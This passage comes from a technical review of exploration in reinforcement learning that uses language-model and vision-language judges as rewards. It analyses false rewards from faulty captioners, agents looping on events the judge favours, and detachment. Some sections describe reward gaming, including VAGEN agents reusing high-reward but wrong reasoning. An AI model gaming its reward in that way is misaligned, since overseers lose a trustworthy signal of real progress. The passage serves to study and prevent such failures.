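| 0.1% of steps | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% of steps | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 5% of steps | 95% | 2% | 71% |

Perfect detection barely raises the share of deserved rewards, while reducing false reports to a twentieth raises it to about half. The last two rows show that if the errors are random, the share also rises as the agent learns to bring the event about more often, so an agent can recover from a bad start. If the false reports come from a place like the lamp, the agent may instead learn to produce more of them, which lowers the share further.

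The chance of a false reward also depends on how often the system checks for the event. With a false report rate of 2 percent, if the system checks at each of 500 steps, the agent is almost certain to receive at least one false reward. If the system checks only once, at the end of the episode, the chance is 2 percent.

### ELLM with a learned captioner

In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues took the captions for ELLM from Crafter's internal data. They also tried a learned captioner for the agent's actions, trained on 847 human-written captions and 900 synthetic ones. It compared the pictures before and after each step, and a small language model, GPT-2, turned the result into a sentence. The captioner also received the changes in the agent's inventory and in the list of nearby objects, which made the test easier than captioning from pictures alone. The goal-suggesting model still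 received its captions from the game.

The new captions were full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood", and varied more than the old verb-noun pairs. Du and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5 so that these sentences would still match the suggested goals. The system missed 11 percent of achievements on average, but it missed chopping grass every time. The people who wrote the captions had described the result, collecting a sapling, and the similarity measure didn't connect the two. An agent that needed this skill would never earn a reward for it, despite the low average miss rate.

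False positives were much more common, especially between achievements that share words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". ELLM's reward rule makes false matches more likely because it uses the best match among all the current goals. If an event had an independent 5 percent chance of falsely matching each of five goals, it would have a 23 percent chance of falsely matching at least one.

In the main text, Du and colleagues call ELLM's performance "overall robust" to the imperfect captioner, but in the figure caption they report performance drops, "especially for ELLM", with results that are still relatively good. The caption is the better description, because ELLM kept working but the errors reduced its performance. They ran the experiment only three times, which is too few to tell how large the reduction was.

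The system used the learned captioner only on steps where an action had succeeded, which probably limited the damage. The captioner could not produce captions for false achievements on the many steps where nothing happened, and those steps produce almost all the false rewards in the base-rate example. An agent might be rewarded for collecting stone when it had collected wood, but collecting wood is also sensible. The experiment shows that ELLM can tolerate some confusion between real achievements, which is easier than tolerating imaginary ones.

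### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang and colleagues removed this protection in 2024. Their agents followed a list of expert instructions, and a vision-language model scored how well the agent's behaviour matched the current instruction. One version of the model received only the latest image, and another, based on ELLM, received a series of recent images. They fine-tuned the models on about 80,000 examples each for Crafter and a grid world, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. The training data included deliberately altered examples that warranted low scores, but the models still gave high scores to behaviour that didn't match the instruction, including two tasks done in the wrong order.

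In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave, agents earned rewards across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs.

The models had looked much better before the agents began to train. For Crafter, Huang and colleagues report that the ELLM-based model had a precision of 0.98 on test examples, so only 2 percent of its rewards were undeserved. They attribute the later failure to situations unlike those in the training data. The rarity of true matches probably contributes as well. If one in six test examples was a true match and the model detected 97 percent of these, a precision of 0.98 implies that it falsely rewarded about 0.4 percent of the others. If only one step in a thousand were a true match, then at the same error rates only about 20 percent of its rewards would be deserved. The figure of 0.98 may also be too high, because the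 accuracy, detection rate and F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) reported for the same model fit a precision of about 0.76.

Huang and colleagues wrote simulated judges that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge, to separate false rewards from other problems. The correct judge rewarded the agent for reaching the places named in the instructions in the right order. A second judge also gave small rewards for coming close to each place. A third rewarded the agent for reaching the places in any order. The agent's goal was to leave through a particular door in a three-room area. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so it is higher when an agent learns sooner.

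| What the agent earns besides the task reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all runs failed | 0% |
| Correct judge | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND bonus and correct judge | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND bonus and judge that rewards near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND bonus and judge that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The near misses included falls, since an agent falling past a ledge can be close to the right spot. With the judge that ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept seeking the reward for the final one, walking left to the door, without first getting the key that opens it. Adding the RND bonus did not break this habit in the time available. With the correct judge alone, the agent learned more slowly than with RND, because the instructions led it over a ladder and a conveyor belt, while the RND agents found they could jump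 straight to a rope.

An agent with only the RND bonus is in the same position as one whose judge misses every success. It did much better than the agents with a faulty judge, so false rewards can be worse than having no judge. This is good evidence because the simulated judges had no other faults. It is less clear that one false reward does more harm than one missed reward. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues compared a judge that missed a given percentage of the correct places with one that gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of the whole map. The second judge harmed learning more, but it also made many more errors, because a map has far more places than a list of instructions has targets.

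Their proposed repair, BiMI, changes the reward in two ways. The agent earns a reward only if its similarity score passes a threshold, which the designers set so that about 90 percent of known successes pass, and it earns this reward only once per instruction. The reward also shrinks if the model reports success suspiciously often:

reward = 1 − p if the score passes the threshold; otherwise 0

Here p is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the model judged the instruction fulfilled. For example, the reward for "climb the ladder" would be 0.4 if the model judged it fulfilled on 60 percent of steps, and 0.99 if it did so on 1 percent.

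The table shows results for the ELLM-based model. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games. The novelty bonus is DEIR, which rewards new observations.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid world | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Judge | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Judge and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
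| Judge with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Judge with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report large improvements over the unrepaired judge. Adding the repaired judge to the novelty bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference in the grid world, and worsened results in Crafter. Crafter suffered partly because an agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for frequent events whether or not the reports are true. The fixed list of instructions was also a handicap, since it led towards a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

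These results count against the simplest version of the combination view. Before the repair, adding a faulty judge to a good novelty bonus nearly halved the score in the grid world, so the bonus didn't correct the judge's mistakes. Better judges now exist, but the simulated judges show that the damage doesn't depend on an outdated model. Any judge that regularly rewards near misses could cause it.

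### Hidden objects and a second camera

Sancaktar and colleagues also worked from images, and found that GPT-4's judgments got worse when something hid the relevant objects. In Robodesk, they replaced the standard view from above with a side view. This seldom hid the drawer or the blocks, but it made the lights on the buttons harder to see and barely showed the bin.

They then added a second camera on the other side of the desk, for the judging stage only. GPT-4 compared each of 200,000 pairs of moments twice, once from each side, and the researchers kept the 139,409 pairs (69.7 percent) for which it gave the same answer. The disagreement on the other 30 percent is only a rough measure of the noise. The researchers used a different version of GPT-4 for each camera, which may explain some of the disagreement. They had also used a hand-written rule to select pairs that contrasted interesting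 moments with dull ones, and random pairs would probably have been harder to judge.

Requiring agreement works well against independent errors. If each view led to the wrong one of two answers 10 percent of the time, both answers would be wrong for 1 percent of pairs, and about 1.2 percent of the pairs that passed the check would be mislabeled. But the check would not catch an error if GPT-4 made the same mistake from both sides.

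The check also discards data. With two cameras, the agent interacted more with the drawer, which is easier to see from the left. With one camera and all 200,000 pairs, it interacted more with the ball and the blocks, which mostly start on the right. The second view therefore improved some parts of the reward and worsened others.

To measure how much GPT-4's errors mattered, Sancaktar and colleagues replaced it with a program that read the simulator's internal data. The program counted a moment as interesting if, for instance, an object was moving, the drawer was open or the robot's hand was almost touching a block. Agents trained on the program's judgments interacted with objects more often than agents trained on either version of GPT-4's judgments. But on average, even the agents trained on GPT-4's judgments interacted with objects more than those trained with Plan2Explore, the curiosity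 method that rewards disagreement among models. So GPT-4's errors reduced the benefit of the judge but didn't eliminate it. Each version had only three runs, and the program is a generous standard because its rules cover most of the tasks the benchmark uses to measure success.

SENSEI's uncertainty bonus may have helped the agent cope with these errors, and Sancaktar and colleagues also removed some errors by hand. In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance staircase for the exit, so they redrew entrance staircases as ordinary floor before showing it the images. Otherwise, this mistake could have become a permanent false reward, because a staircase does not move and an agent can stand next to it indefinitely.

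### Stricter standards for a reward

More recent vision-language models still make errors of this kind. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

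A designer can reduce false rewards by requiring the model to assign a higher probability to success before an attempt is rewarded. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model with four billion parameters to decide from video whether a robot arm had completed tasks such as stacking blocks. They checked its decisions against 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand. When the model answered yes or no, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that false positives dropped significantly.

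With only 18 failures in the sample, the true false positive rate of the plain yes-or-no method could be anywhere from about 22 to 69 percent. Guo and colleagues also didn't train a robot without the cut-off for comparison, so its effect on learning is unknown. They used the model to select successes from hundreds of simulated attempts per task, and the robot then learned to imitate those successes. Losing some real successes does little harm when there are plenty of others. But an exploring agent may find a hidden passage only once in a million steps, and if a strict cut-off rejects that one event, the agent has nothing to learn from.

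In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) took no such precautions when they trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a vision-language model's verdicts as the reward. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

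Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the model receives. It starts with 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked the moments of success, and cuts each into clips that end at successive steps. A second vision-language model looks at mistakes and proposes a better instruction. The system keeps the new instruction if it raises

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

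and repeats this 100 times. The small weight makes false rewards matter far more than missed ones. Taken to its extreme, though, this preference produces an instruction that makes the model reject everything, which already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers from that, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starting points and choose the best result.

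Robots trained with the improved instructions learned better than those trained with other vision-language rewards in a range of simulated tasks, and the method also worked on a real robot putting a lid on a pot. In these experiments the model judged each episode only once, at the end, which further limits the chances for false rewards. But Demo2Reward needs examples of success, and an agent exploring an unknown world has no examples of events it hasn't yet discovered.

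In the base-rate example, a stricter threshold might lower detection from 95 to 80 percent and false reports from 2 to 0.1 percent. The share of rewards that are deserved would then rise from 4.5 to 44 percent. This improvement is worth the lower detection rate if the errors are uncertain guesses. A threshold does little against confident errors, such as when the model identifies a lamp as a key with a probability of 0.99.

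### When a captioner behaves like a noisy TV

A captioner can trap an agent as a noisy TV does if it keeps producing different wrong captions for the same place. Suppose a dark corner where nothing moves makes the captioner pick one of 1,000 captions at random at each step, and the judge approves 50 of them. Even with Motif's discount for repetition, the agent then earns a reward of about 9.2 in 200 steps, exactly as much as from the screen with random scenes.

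This version of the problem can be reduced by multiplying the judge's score by RND, a prediction-error bonus based on pictures, or a measure of learning progress, though this doesn't work for a real television. The raw picture of the corner hardly changes, so any of these would soon fade there and remove most of the reward for staying. A count of captions would not, because it relies on the same faulty descriptions as the judge.

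A captioner that gives the same wrong caption every time creates a false goal instead. With Motif's discount, 200 steps under the lamp would earn the agent only about 1.2, as much as opening one door again and again, so it has little reason to stay after the first reward. But the discount resets each episode, so the agent has a reason to visit the lamp every time. The detour may be harmless, but if the false goal lies at the bottom of a cliff, it can end the episode before the agent has achieved anything. Without a discount, the agent could stay under the lamp indefinitely, much as it would in front of a television, even though what it sees under the lamp is perfectly predictable.

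Errors spread evenly over all states slow learning and may discourage the agent from ending an episode, but they don't act like a noisy TV, because they don't make any one state more rewarding than another. When a description omits a useful event, the agent gets no reward for it and may never return to it, which is the opposite of a noisy TV's effect. Bias in the judge towards certain wording is a separate problem, since it can mislead an agent even when every caption is true.

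Researchers could tell these cases apart with a few simple checks. They could caption the same picture many times, and then slightly different views of the same place, to see whether the errors vary or repeat. They could also have people label a random sample of uneventful steps at several points in training. If the false positive rate stays at 2 percent, about 4 steps in a sample of 200 will have a false report. If that count climbs to 20 while the agent's reward rises, the agent is probably learning to seek out the captioner's mistakes.

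## Repeating what the judge likes

Even with accurate captions and a sensible judge, an agent can earn a lot of reward by repeating one event that the judge likes. Novelty rewards largely avoid this failure because they shrink when the agent repeats itself. Several designers of judge-based systems added simple novelty measures to the judge, then tested what happens without them.

### Why looping pays

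Motif's reward model gives many of its highest scores in NetHack to useful events such as opening doors. But Klissarov and colleagues' list of top messages also includes "It's a wall." and a question about whether to eat a dead rat on the floor. An agent can produce both at will, by walking into the wall again or by declining the rat and then trying again to eat it.

Suppose that killing a monster scores 1 and the agent manages it every 20 steps, while walking into a wall scores 0.1 and the agent can do it at every step. With a discount γ of 0.99, killing monsters forever is worth about 4.5, and walking into the wall forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Walking into the wall is the better policy, so further training only makes the agent do it more reliably.

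A more accurate judge could score the wall at zero, which would remove the easiest loops. It could not score doors and monsters at zero, because those events are useful the first time. The judge's reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current observation, so the system needs some record of the past to reward the first opening of a door more than the hundredth.

### The threshold and the episodic count

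Motif keeps a very small record. For a message m, the agent earns

reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε; otherwise 0

Here r(m) is the reward model's score, which Klissarov and colleagues first standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The threshold ε is the median score. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, including the current appearance, and β is 3.

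| Appearance in the episode | Reward, as a share of the first | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3rd | 0.037 | 1.162 |
| 10th | 0.001 | 1.198 |
| 100th | 0.000001 | 1.202 |

One message can earn the agent at most about 1.202 times its first reward, however long the episode lasts. The first ten rewards add up to 1.1975 times the first, and all the later ones together add less than 0.005, the area under the curve 1/x³ from x = 10 onwards. Adding up more terms gives a limit of 1.20206. In the example above, the agent could earn at most 0.12 per episode from the wall instead of 10.

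The total has a limit only if β is greater than 1. At β = 1, it keeps growing for as long as the agent repeats itself, but ever more slowly. The limit is 2.61 at β = 1.5 and 1.645 at β = 2. ELLM's once-per-episode rule corresponds to an infinite β and a limit of exactly 1.

The count resets to zero after each episode, so over 1,000 games the same message can earn the agent up to 1,202 times its first reward. Keeping the count throughout training would prevent this, but the reward would then run out for good. Resetting the count does not normally give the agent a reason to die early and start again, because its return covers only the current episode. It could if the designers trained the agent as though episodes never ended, as Burda and colleagues did when they trained agents on the RND bonus alone.

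### What the count treats as a repeat

The formula counts captions and treats two events as the same only if their captions match exactly. This works well in NetHack, which builds its messages from fixed phrases. A learned captioner may word the same event differently each time. When Du and colleagues trained a captioner for ELLM, their synthetic examples used between three and eight wordings for each kind of event. If a captioner had eight ways to describe chopping a tree and the system counted each separately, the limit for chopping trees would rise from 1.2 to about 9.6. Counting places no limit on text that never repeats, like the captions on the random screen discussed earlier.

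Identical captions for different events cause the opposite problem. Every door produces the message "The door opens.", so an agent earns as much for that message by opening ten different doors as by opening the same door ten times. The second staircase down earns an eighth of what the first did. Motif's agents still reached deeper levels, perhaps because a new level also brings messages the agent has not yet seen in that game.

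A designer could count each message together with the agent's position. Each new door would then earn the full reward, but so would each new stretch of wall. The designer still has to judge which repeats are worthwhile when choosing what to count, because counting alone doesn't determine this.

### What happens without the count

Klissarov and colleagues tested the count on NetHack's score task by setting β to 0, which gives every repeat the full reward. The agent got stuck in endless loops. The judge had encouraged it to interact with armour, weapons and other objects, which is a standard way for players to get stronger. But this task's version of the game lacked the actions needed to use those objects, so the agent kept pursuing something it could not achieve. Other values of β and different thresholds made little difference. They conclude that some form of counting is critical to the method.

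Part of this failure comes from the missing actions, and an agent that could put on the armour might have escaped that particular loop. Zheng and colleagues gave their agents a somewhat wider choice, with ready-made commands for eating, drinking potions and casting spells, and still found that one system failed without a count. That system was their simplified version of ELLM, which rewards messages for resembling a sentence about good play:

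reward(m) = similarity(m, sentence) / N(m)³

With the division by N(m)³, it matched or came close to Motif. Without the division, its success rate was zero on all three tasks tested.

The result is striking, but the test was harsh. This reward has no threshold, so even a message that only loosely resembles the sentence earns something every time it appears. Zheng and colleagues say the version without the count uses ELLM in its original form, but the original rewards each goal only once per episode, so the version that failed had no protection against repetition. They did not run the same test on ONI's own judges, which reject unhelpful messages outright and might have done better.

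Du and colleagues let the original ELLM reward the same goal repeatedly, in both Crafter and the tidying simulation Housekeep. The agent learned only to repeat a small set of easy goals, so giving an agent a list of sensible goals evidently doesn't make it work through them all. This is the most convincing of the three tests, because ELLM kept its threshold and a language model still chose the goals.

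Even with this rule, the agent can be rewarded twice for the same action when the captions are unreliable. With the learned captioner, chopping a tree was very likely to register as both "chop tree" and "chop grass". If both goals are on the list and the system crosses off only one, the agent can earn a second reward by chopping another tree.

Suppressing repetition also discourages useful skills that are repetitive. After the exploration phase, Du and colleagues tested their agents on several tasks, including Deforestation, which requires chopping four trees in a row. They expected most agents to have chopped a tree while exploring but seldom four, since only the first earned a reward. Even so, ELLM was the only method with some success on every later task, including this one. Still, a player who needs wood for a table, a sword and a pickaxe has good reason to chop more than one tree, and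 a count gives no reward for the later trees, so another reward has to make up for it.

### Staying beside the chest

An agent can also exploit a fixed judge by staying in one place. In SENSEI's chest task, Sancaktar and colleagues trained one agent on the judge's reward alone. It often reached the chest with the key, then just hovered around it.

SENSEI's judge scores pictures, and it gives a high score to a picture of the agent next to the chest with the key. The agent earns that score at every step it stays there. Opening the chest ends the episode and earns at most one more reward. With 400 steps left and a γ of 0.99, staying is worth about 98 times the score for a single step, so the reward for opening the chest would have to be about 98 times that score before the agent preferred to open it.

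In the other task, where the key opens a door, the judge-only agent often picked up the key but then didn't explore the room well enough to find the door. The reward model also receives a signal for whether the agent has picked something up. An agent that already has the key may therefore keep getting a higher score wherever it goes, which would give it little incentive to find the door quickly.

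The disagreement bonus in the full system works against both problems. Hovering soon becomes predictable, so the prediction networks agree about it, but the result of a rarely tried action, such as opening the chest, remains uncertain. SENSEI's switch between the two rewards also helps, because it simultaneously lowers the reward for staying and raises the reward for trying something new.

A count could remove the reward for staying, but it would not by itself give the agent a reason to open the chest. Motif's agents did not face this dilemma. When training agents on the judge's reward alone, Klissarov and colleagues let the game continue after the agent reached the goal, so the agent did not lose future reward by succeeding.

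Another possible remedy is to reward changes in the judge's score instead of the score itself. Ng, Harada and Russell described this approach, potential-based shaping, in 1999. If J is the judge's score, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

reward = γJ(s′) − J(s)

Suppose J is 1 beside the chest and 0 once the episode is over. Each step of hovering then earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which adds up to −1 after discounting if the agent hovers forever. Opening the chest earns 0 − 1 = −1 immediately. The agent no longer gains by staying, and even a small task reward for opening the chest makes that the better choice. Without a task reward, though, the two choices are equal, so this method can guide an agent towards a known goal but can't drive exploration by itself. It also suits pictures better than game messages, because a message like "The door opens." disappears after a step, and the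 agent would then lose the reward it had just earned.

### Did the count do the work, or the judge?

These failures suggest that the new systems may owe their success to the old novelty measure. If so, an agent with only the novelty measure should do nearly as well as one that also has a judge. The table lists the relevant comparisons. For SENSEI, the novelty measure is the disagreement bonus.

| System and task | Judge and novelty measure | Judge alone | Novelty measure alone |
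|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, NetHack score | beats agents trained on the score itself | endless loops | not competitive with Motif |
| ELLM, Crafter | about 6 achievements | repeats a few easy goals | under 3 achievements |
| Simplified ELLM, three NetHack tasks | close to Motif or level with it | zero success | not tested |
| SENSEI, key and chest | completes the task most often | hovers beside the chest | completes the task less often |

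The Motif entry in the last column comes from the baseline that gives every message a value of 1, which Klissarov and colleagues call Motif without the language model. They don't say whether they kept the count, but judging by the name, they probably removed only the judge's scores. The agent would then earn 1/N(m)³ for each message, a pure novelty bonus on captions. They tested this baseline on the score task, the fourth-level staircase task and the Oracle task, with and without the task reward. NovelD, an established method that combines a novelty measure similar to RND with an episodic count, was not competitive with Motif either.

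One reason is probably the number of messages available. The count limits how much the agent can earn from each message, but not how many different messages it can collect. Zheng and colleagues recorded roughly 70,000 different captions in some of their NetHack runs. Many describe mistakes, such as pressing a key that does nothing or kicking the pet kitten. If every message has a value of 1, the agent earns as much for its first kick as for finding its first hidden passage.

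The baseline might have done better with other settings. Klissarov and colleagues say they tuned every method they compared with Motif, but they list the settings they tried for every method except this one. The small MiniHack maps described earlier also show that counting messages can be enough when there are few distractions. But ELLM's comparison, like Motif's, suggests that the count alone does not explain the results, since the agent rewarded for any verb-noun goal had the same once-per-episode rule as ELLM.

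The simplified ELLM's good results on the early NetHack tasks suggest that the judge's part can be fairly crude. But even there, the agent also needed the count.

Motif depends on its count more than Klissarov and colleagues suggest when they compare it with earlier methods and call the count a "mere normalizing procedure". They report endless loops when the count is missing. The phrase does fairly describe how simple the count is. A designer can add it in a line or two of code, whereas the judge needs a large language model and a reward model trained on its choices. The exact exponent also hardly mattered, and ELLM managed with a different rule.

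When the reward is the product of a judge's score and a novelty term, there is no clear way to tell which contributed more. Removing either one ruins the result, so nearly all of the gain could be credited to either. The experiments in Motif, ELLM and SENSEI do show that adding a judge worked better than using novelty alone, and that no judge worked well without some protection against repetition.

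### A judge that knows what has already happened

A count is the same whether the agent opens a hundred different doors or one door a hundred times. A judge with a record of the episode might be able to distinguish the two. Du and colleagues suggested in 2023 that designers describe the agent's past achievements to the language model. One of their prompts told the model to favour actions the agent hadn't achieved before, but it described only the current scene, so the model couldn't identify those actions. OMNI's judge does receive such a record, but it doesn't reward individual steps.

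The main obstacle is the time and money needed to query the language model. ELLM limits both by storing the model's responses and reusing them. Without this, Du and colleagues estimate that a single run of five million steps would spend 27 hours on queries and cost thousands of dollars. If the prompt also listed which of Crafter's 22 achievements the agent had completed, the same scene could appear with up to 2²², or about 4.2 million, different lists. Many of these are impossible because some achievements require others, but stored responses would still be much less useful. A distilled reward model would avoid the repeated queries, but it would need the list as an input.

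Asking the judge only once, at the end of the episode, takes less compute. In 2023 Klissarov and colleagues considered this impractical for long games because language models could read only a limited amount of text. This is less of a problem now, since a game of 50,000 steps with messages on 15 percent of its screens produces 7,500 short messages, which current models can read in one go. But it is hard to tell from a single score which of the 50,000 steps deserved it.

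Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, used an end-of-episode judgment for shorter tasks, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated online shop. A language-model agent looks back at its own attempt and estimates φ, the share of the subtasks it completed. Its intrinsic reward is

reward = φ − Φ if this is positive; otherwise 0

where Φ is the best average success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task has reached. If the best group succeeded 40 percent of the time, an attempt with a φ of 0.7 earns 0.3, and one with a φ of 0.3 earns nothing. Finding the product ten times in one attempt doesn't complete any more subtasks than finding it once, so an accurate estimate of φ gives the agent no reason to loop.

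Zhang and colleagues say that this reward favours growing ability over repeated partial progress. The formula supports that only in part, because Φ records complete successes and not earlier values of φ. Suppose the agent always finds the right product but never buys it, and φ is 0.5 each time. Φ stays at zero, so the agent earns 0.5 for the same partial progress in every round of training. RetroAgent beat a standard training method on all four of its benchmarks, including by 27.1 percent in the box-pushing game Sokoban. But the agent also stored written lessons from earlier attempts, so these gains don't measure the effect of the reward alone.

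A judge that sees the record may still reward pointless repeats. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested judges on complete records of language-model agents that use software tools. When a tool call had failed, the judges tended to reward any further attempt, even an exact repeat of the failed call. They also tended to favour agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. An exploring agent trained by such a judge could learn to repeat a failed action indefinitely. Similarly, two of the models in the potion game described earlier kept returning to familiar recipes.

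Some systems use ordinary software to track what an agent has already done. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) rewards an agent for behaviour that has not appeared earlier in the same session. It measures novelty without a language model, using fixed rules based on code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run. This only works when the agent's environment is a program that the designers can inspect.

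*VAGEN* (2025) combines such a record with a check on whether the repeated behaviour is right. It trains vision-language agents partly on the quality of their written reasoning, and the agents learned to reuse sentences that had earned high rewards, even when they were wrong. *VAGEN* therefore tracks the agent's most frequent sentences and compares its reasoning with the true state of the environment. It penalises the agent only when it appears to be blindly repeating a wrong answer. Unlike Motif's count, this doesn't discourage useful repetition, but it requires access to the true state, which an agent exploring an unknown world doesn't have.

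Showing a model only the relevant part of the past also keeps costs down. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose new arrangements of objects for a robot to try on a table. They point out that a model without a memory of earlier attempts tends to repeat its suggestions. Their system therefore stores each arrangement as a list of objects and relations, such as a block stacked on a tray, and shows the model past arrangements that resemble the current one. The robot's scenes were 82 to 122 percent as varied as those of human experts. This is only indirect support for a judge with a memory, because the model chose what to try and did not set a reward, and other parts of the system filtered out impossible plans.

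A more direct test could use Motif's score task with β set to 0, the setting that produced the endless loops. One judge would see only the current message, and another would also see the earlier messages from the same game and where each appeared. If the second judge stopped the loops and still rewarded each new door, it would do something that counting messages can't. If the loops continued, the few lines of code that count messages would remain the better safeguard.

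## Losing the way back to promising places

An agent that no longer repeats itself can still abandon a place it has only half explored. A judge's reward should help with one cause, detachment, because the reward doesn't run out over training. But whether the agent goes back also depends on what it remembers, how its random actions affect the trip, and what the judge rewards closer to the start.

### How a used-up bonus strands an agent

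Ecoffet and colleagues explain detachment with an example of two mazes. To add numbers, suppose each maze is a corridor of 100 squares, the agent starts between them, and it earns a reward of 1/√N the Nth time it steps on a square.

The agent happens to go west first. By the time it has crossed the first 50 squares 400 times, each gives a bonus of only 0.05, while square 51 would still give 1. Then a few random actions take it east, where every square is new. It follows the bonuses to the end of the eastern corridor and keeps returning until those squares also give only 0.05.

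An agent with a complete map and a perfect record of its visits would now go back west. With a discount γ of 0.99, the total discounted bonus is about 25.6 for a trip along the whole western corridor, nearly all of it from the 50 new squares, and about 3.1 for a trip east. But a neural network has no such map or record. While it learns the eastern corridor, it tends to overwrite what it had learned about the western one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It then has to relearn how to cross the first 50 squares, each of which now gives a twentieth of its original bonus.

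*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) also attributes detachment to the combination of a distant bonus and forgetting. Planning doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) describes detachment in a robot that planned by drawing action sequences at random and refining the best ones. Once the robot had used up the bonus near its starting position, the planner had trouble finding any sequence that reached the edge of the explored area. Giving the planner a memory of past trajectories helped, because some of them had reached that edge.

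A bonus could also grow back the longer the agent stayed away from a state, as it did for Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990, according to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022). Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent could then repeat the same cycle of exploring and forgetting indefinitely. Training on stored experience could prevent the forgetting, but they point out that the store would have to be very large to still contain experience of the abandoned area when the agent needs it.

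*PC-PG* (2020) tested a novelty bonus in a world much like the two mazes. The agent chooses between two long chains of states, called combination locks, where mistakes lead to a dead end. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. An agent with an RND bonus reached the end of one chain, but it was the better chain only about half the time, as one would expect if the agent settled on a chain by chance. The paper's own method keeps a collection of earlier policies that together cover both chains, and it reached the larger reward in every run.

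### Derailment

Derailment occurs when an agent tries to return to a promising place but its own random actions prevent it from getting there. Most learning algorithms add randomness to every action so that the agent discovers new things. If reaching a ledge takes 100 exact actions and the agent replaces 5 percent of its actions with wrong ones, it arrives on about 0.6 percent of its attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). Reducing the randomness to 1 percent raises this to about 37 percent, but the agent then explores very little once it arrives.

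An agent should therefore act predictably in familiar states and experiment at the edge of what it has explored. A network could in principle learn to do this by being less certain of its actions in unfamiliar states, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that neural networks are often overconfident in situations unlike their training data. The usual correction is to reward the agent for varying its actions, but this reward applies equally along the whole route, including the parts the agent already knows.

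Their simulated robot arm provides some evidence of derailment. They gave a comparison agent a count bonus for reaching new combinations of features such as arm position and contact with the object. In all 20 runs, the agent discovered how to touch the object and how to grip it with both sides of its gripper. But in 18 of them, it gripped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. Gripping, the rarer event, earned a larger bonus, but this was evidently not enough to make the agent repeat such a delicate action. It never put the object on the target shelf.

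### Go-Explore's archive

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to prevent both problems by separating the return from the exploration. The method repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored place from an archive, favouring places that it has seldom visited or that recently led to discoveries.
2. It returns the agent there without any random exploration, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
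3. It explores from there, for instance with 100 random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces the stored route to an old place if it has found a better one.

The method groups similar screens into cells. The 2019 version shrank each Atari screen to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey, and put screens that then looked the same in the same cell. Every cell in the archive always has some chance of being selected. In the two-maze example, square 50 of the western corridor would stay in the archive throughout the eastern detour, and the agent wouldn't need to remember how to get there.

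A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes under random disturbances, because a fixed list of actions would fail if the game changed slightly. In the 2021 version, the resulting agents averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. When the cells also recorded the room, position, level and keys, the average rose to about 1.73 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

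An agent can't restore a saved state outside a simulator, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a network to follow the stored route back, one cell at a time. With the same detailed cells, this version averaged 97,728 points, far fewer than with restored states but still well above earlier methods. The archive is therefore useful even when the agent has to travel back itself.

### What a lasting reward changes

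Suppose a fixed judge replaces the count in the two corridors and gives a reward of 1 for each door, once per episode. The explored half of the western corridor has doors at squares 25 and 50. The eastern corridor has five doors, one every 20 squares.

The agent still gets a reward of 1 for each of the two western doors, so its incentive to relearn the route is as strong as it was the first time. Under the count bonus, that incentive had shrunk to a twentieth of its original strength.

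But the agent also has to prefer the western corridor, and a trip east is worth about 2.8, compared with 1.4 for the part of the western corridor it knows. If there are ten more doors further west, one every five squares, the full trip west is worth about 6.0. The agent can't learn this from its rewards because it has never opened those doors, so it keeps going east, where the reward doesn't shrink with repeated trips.

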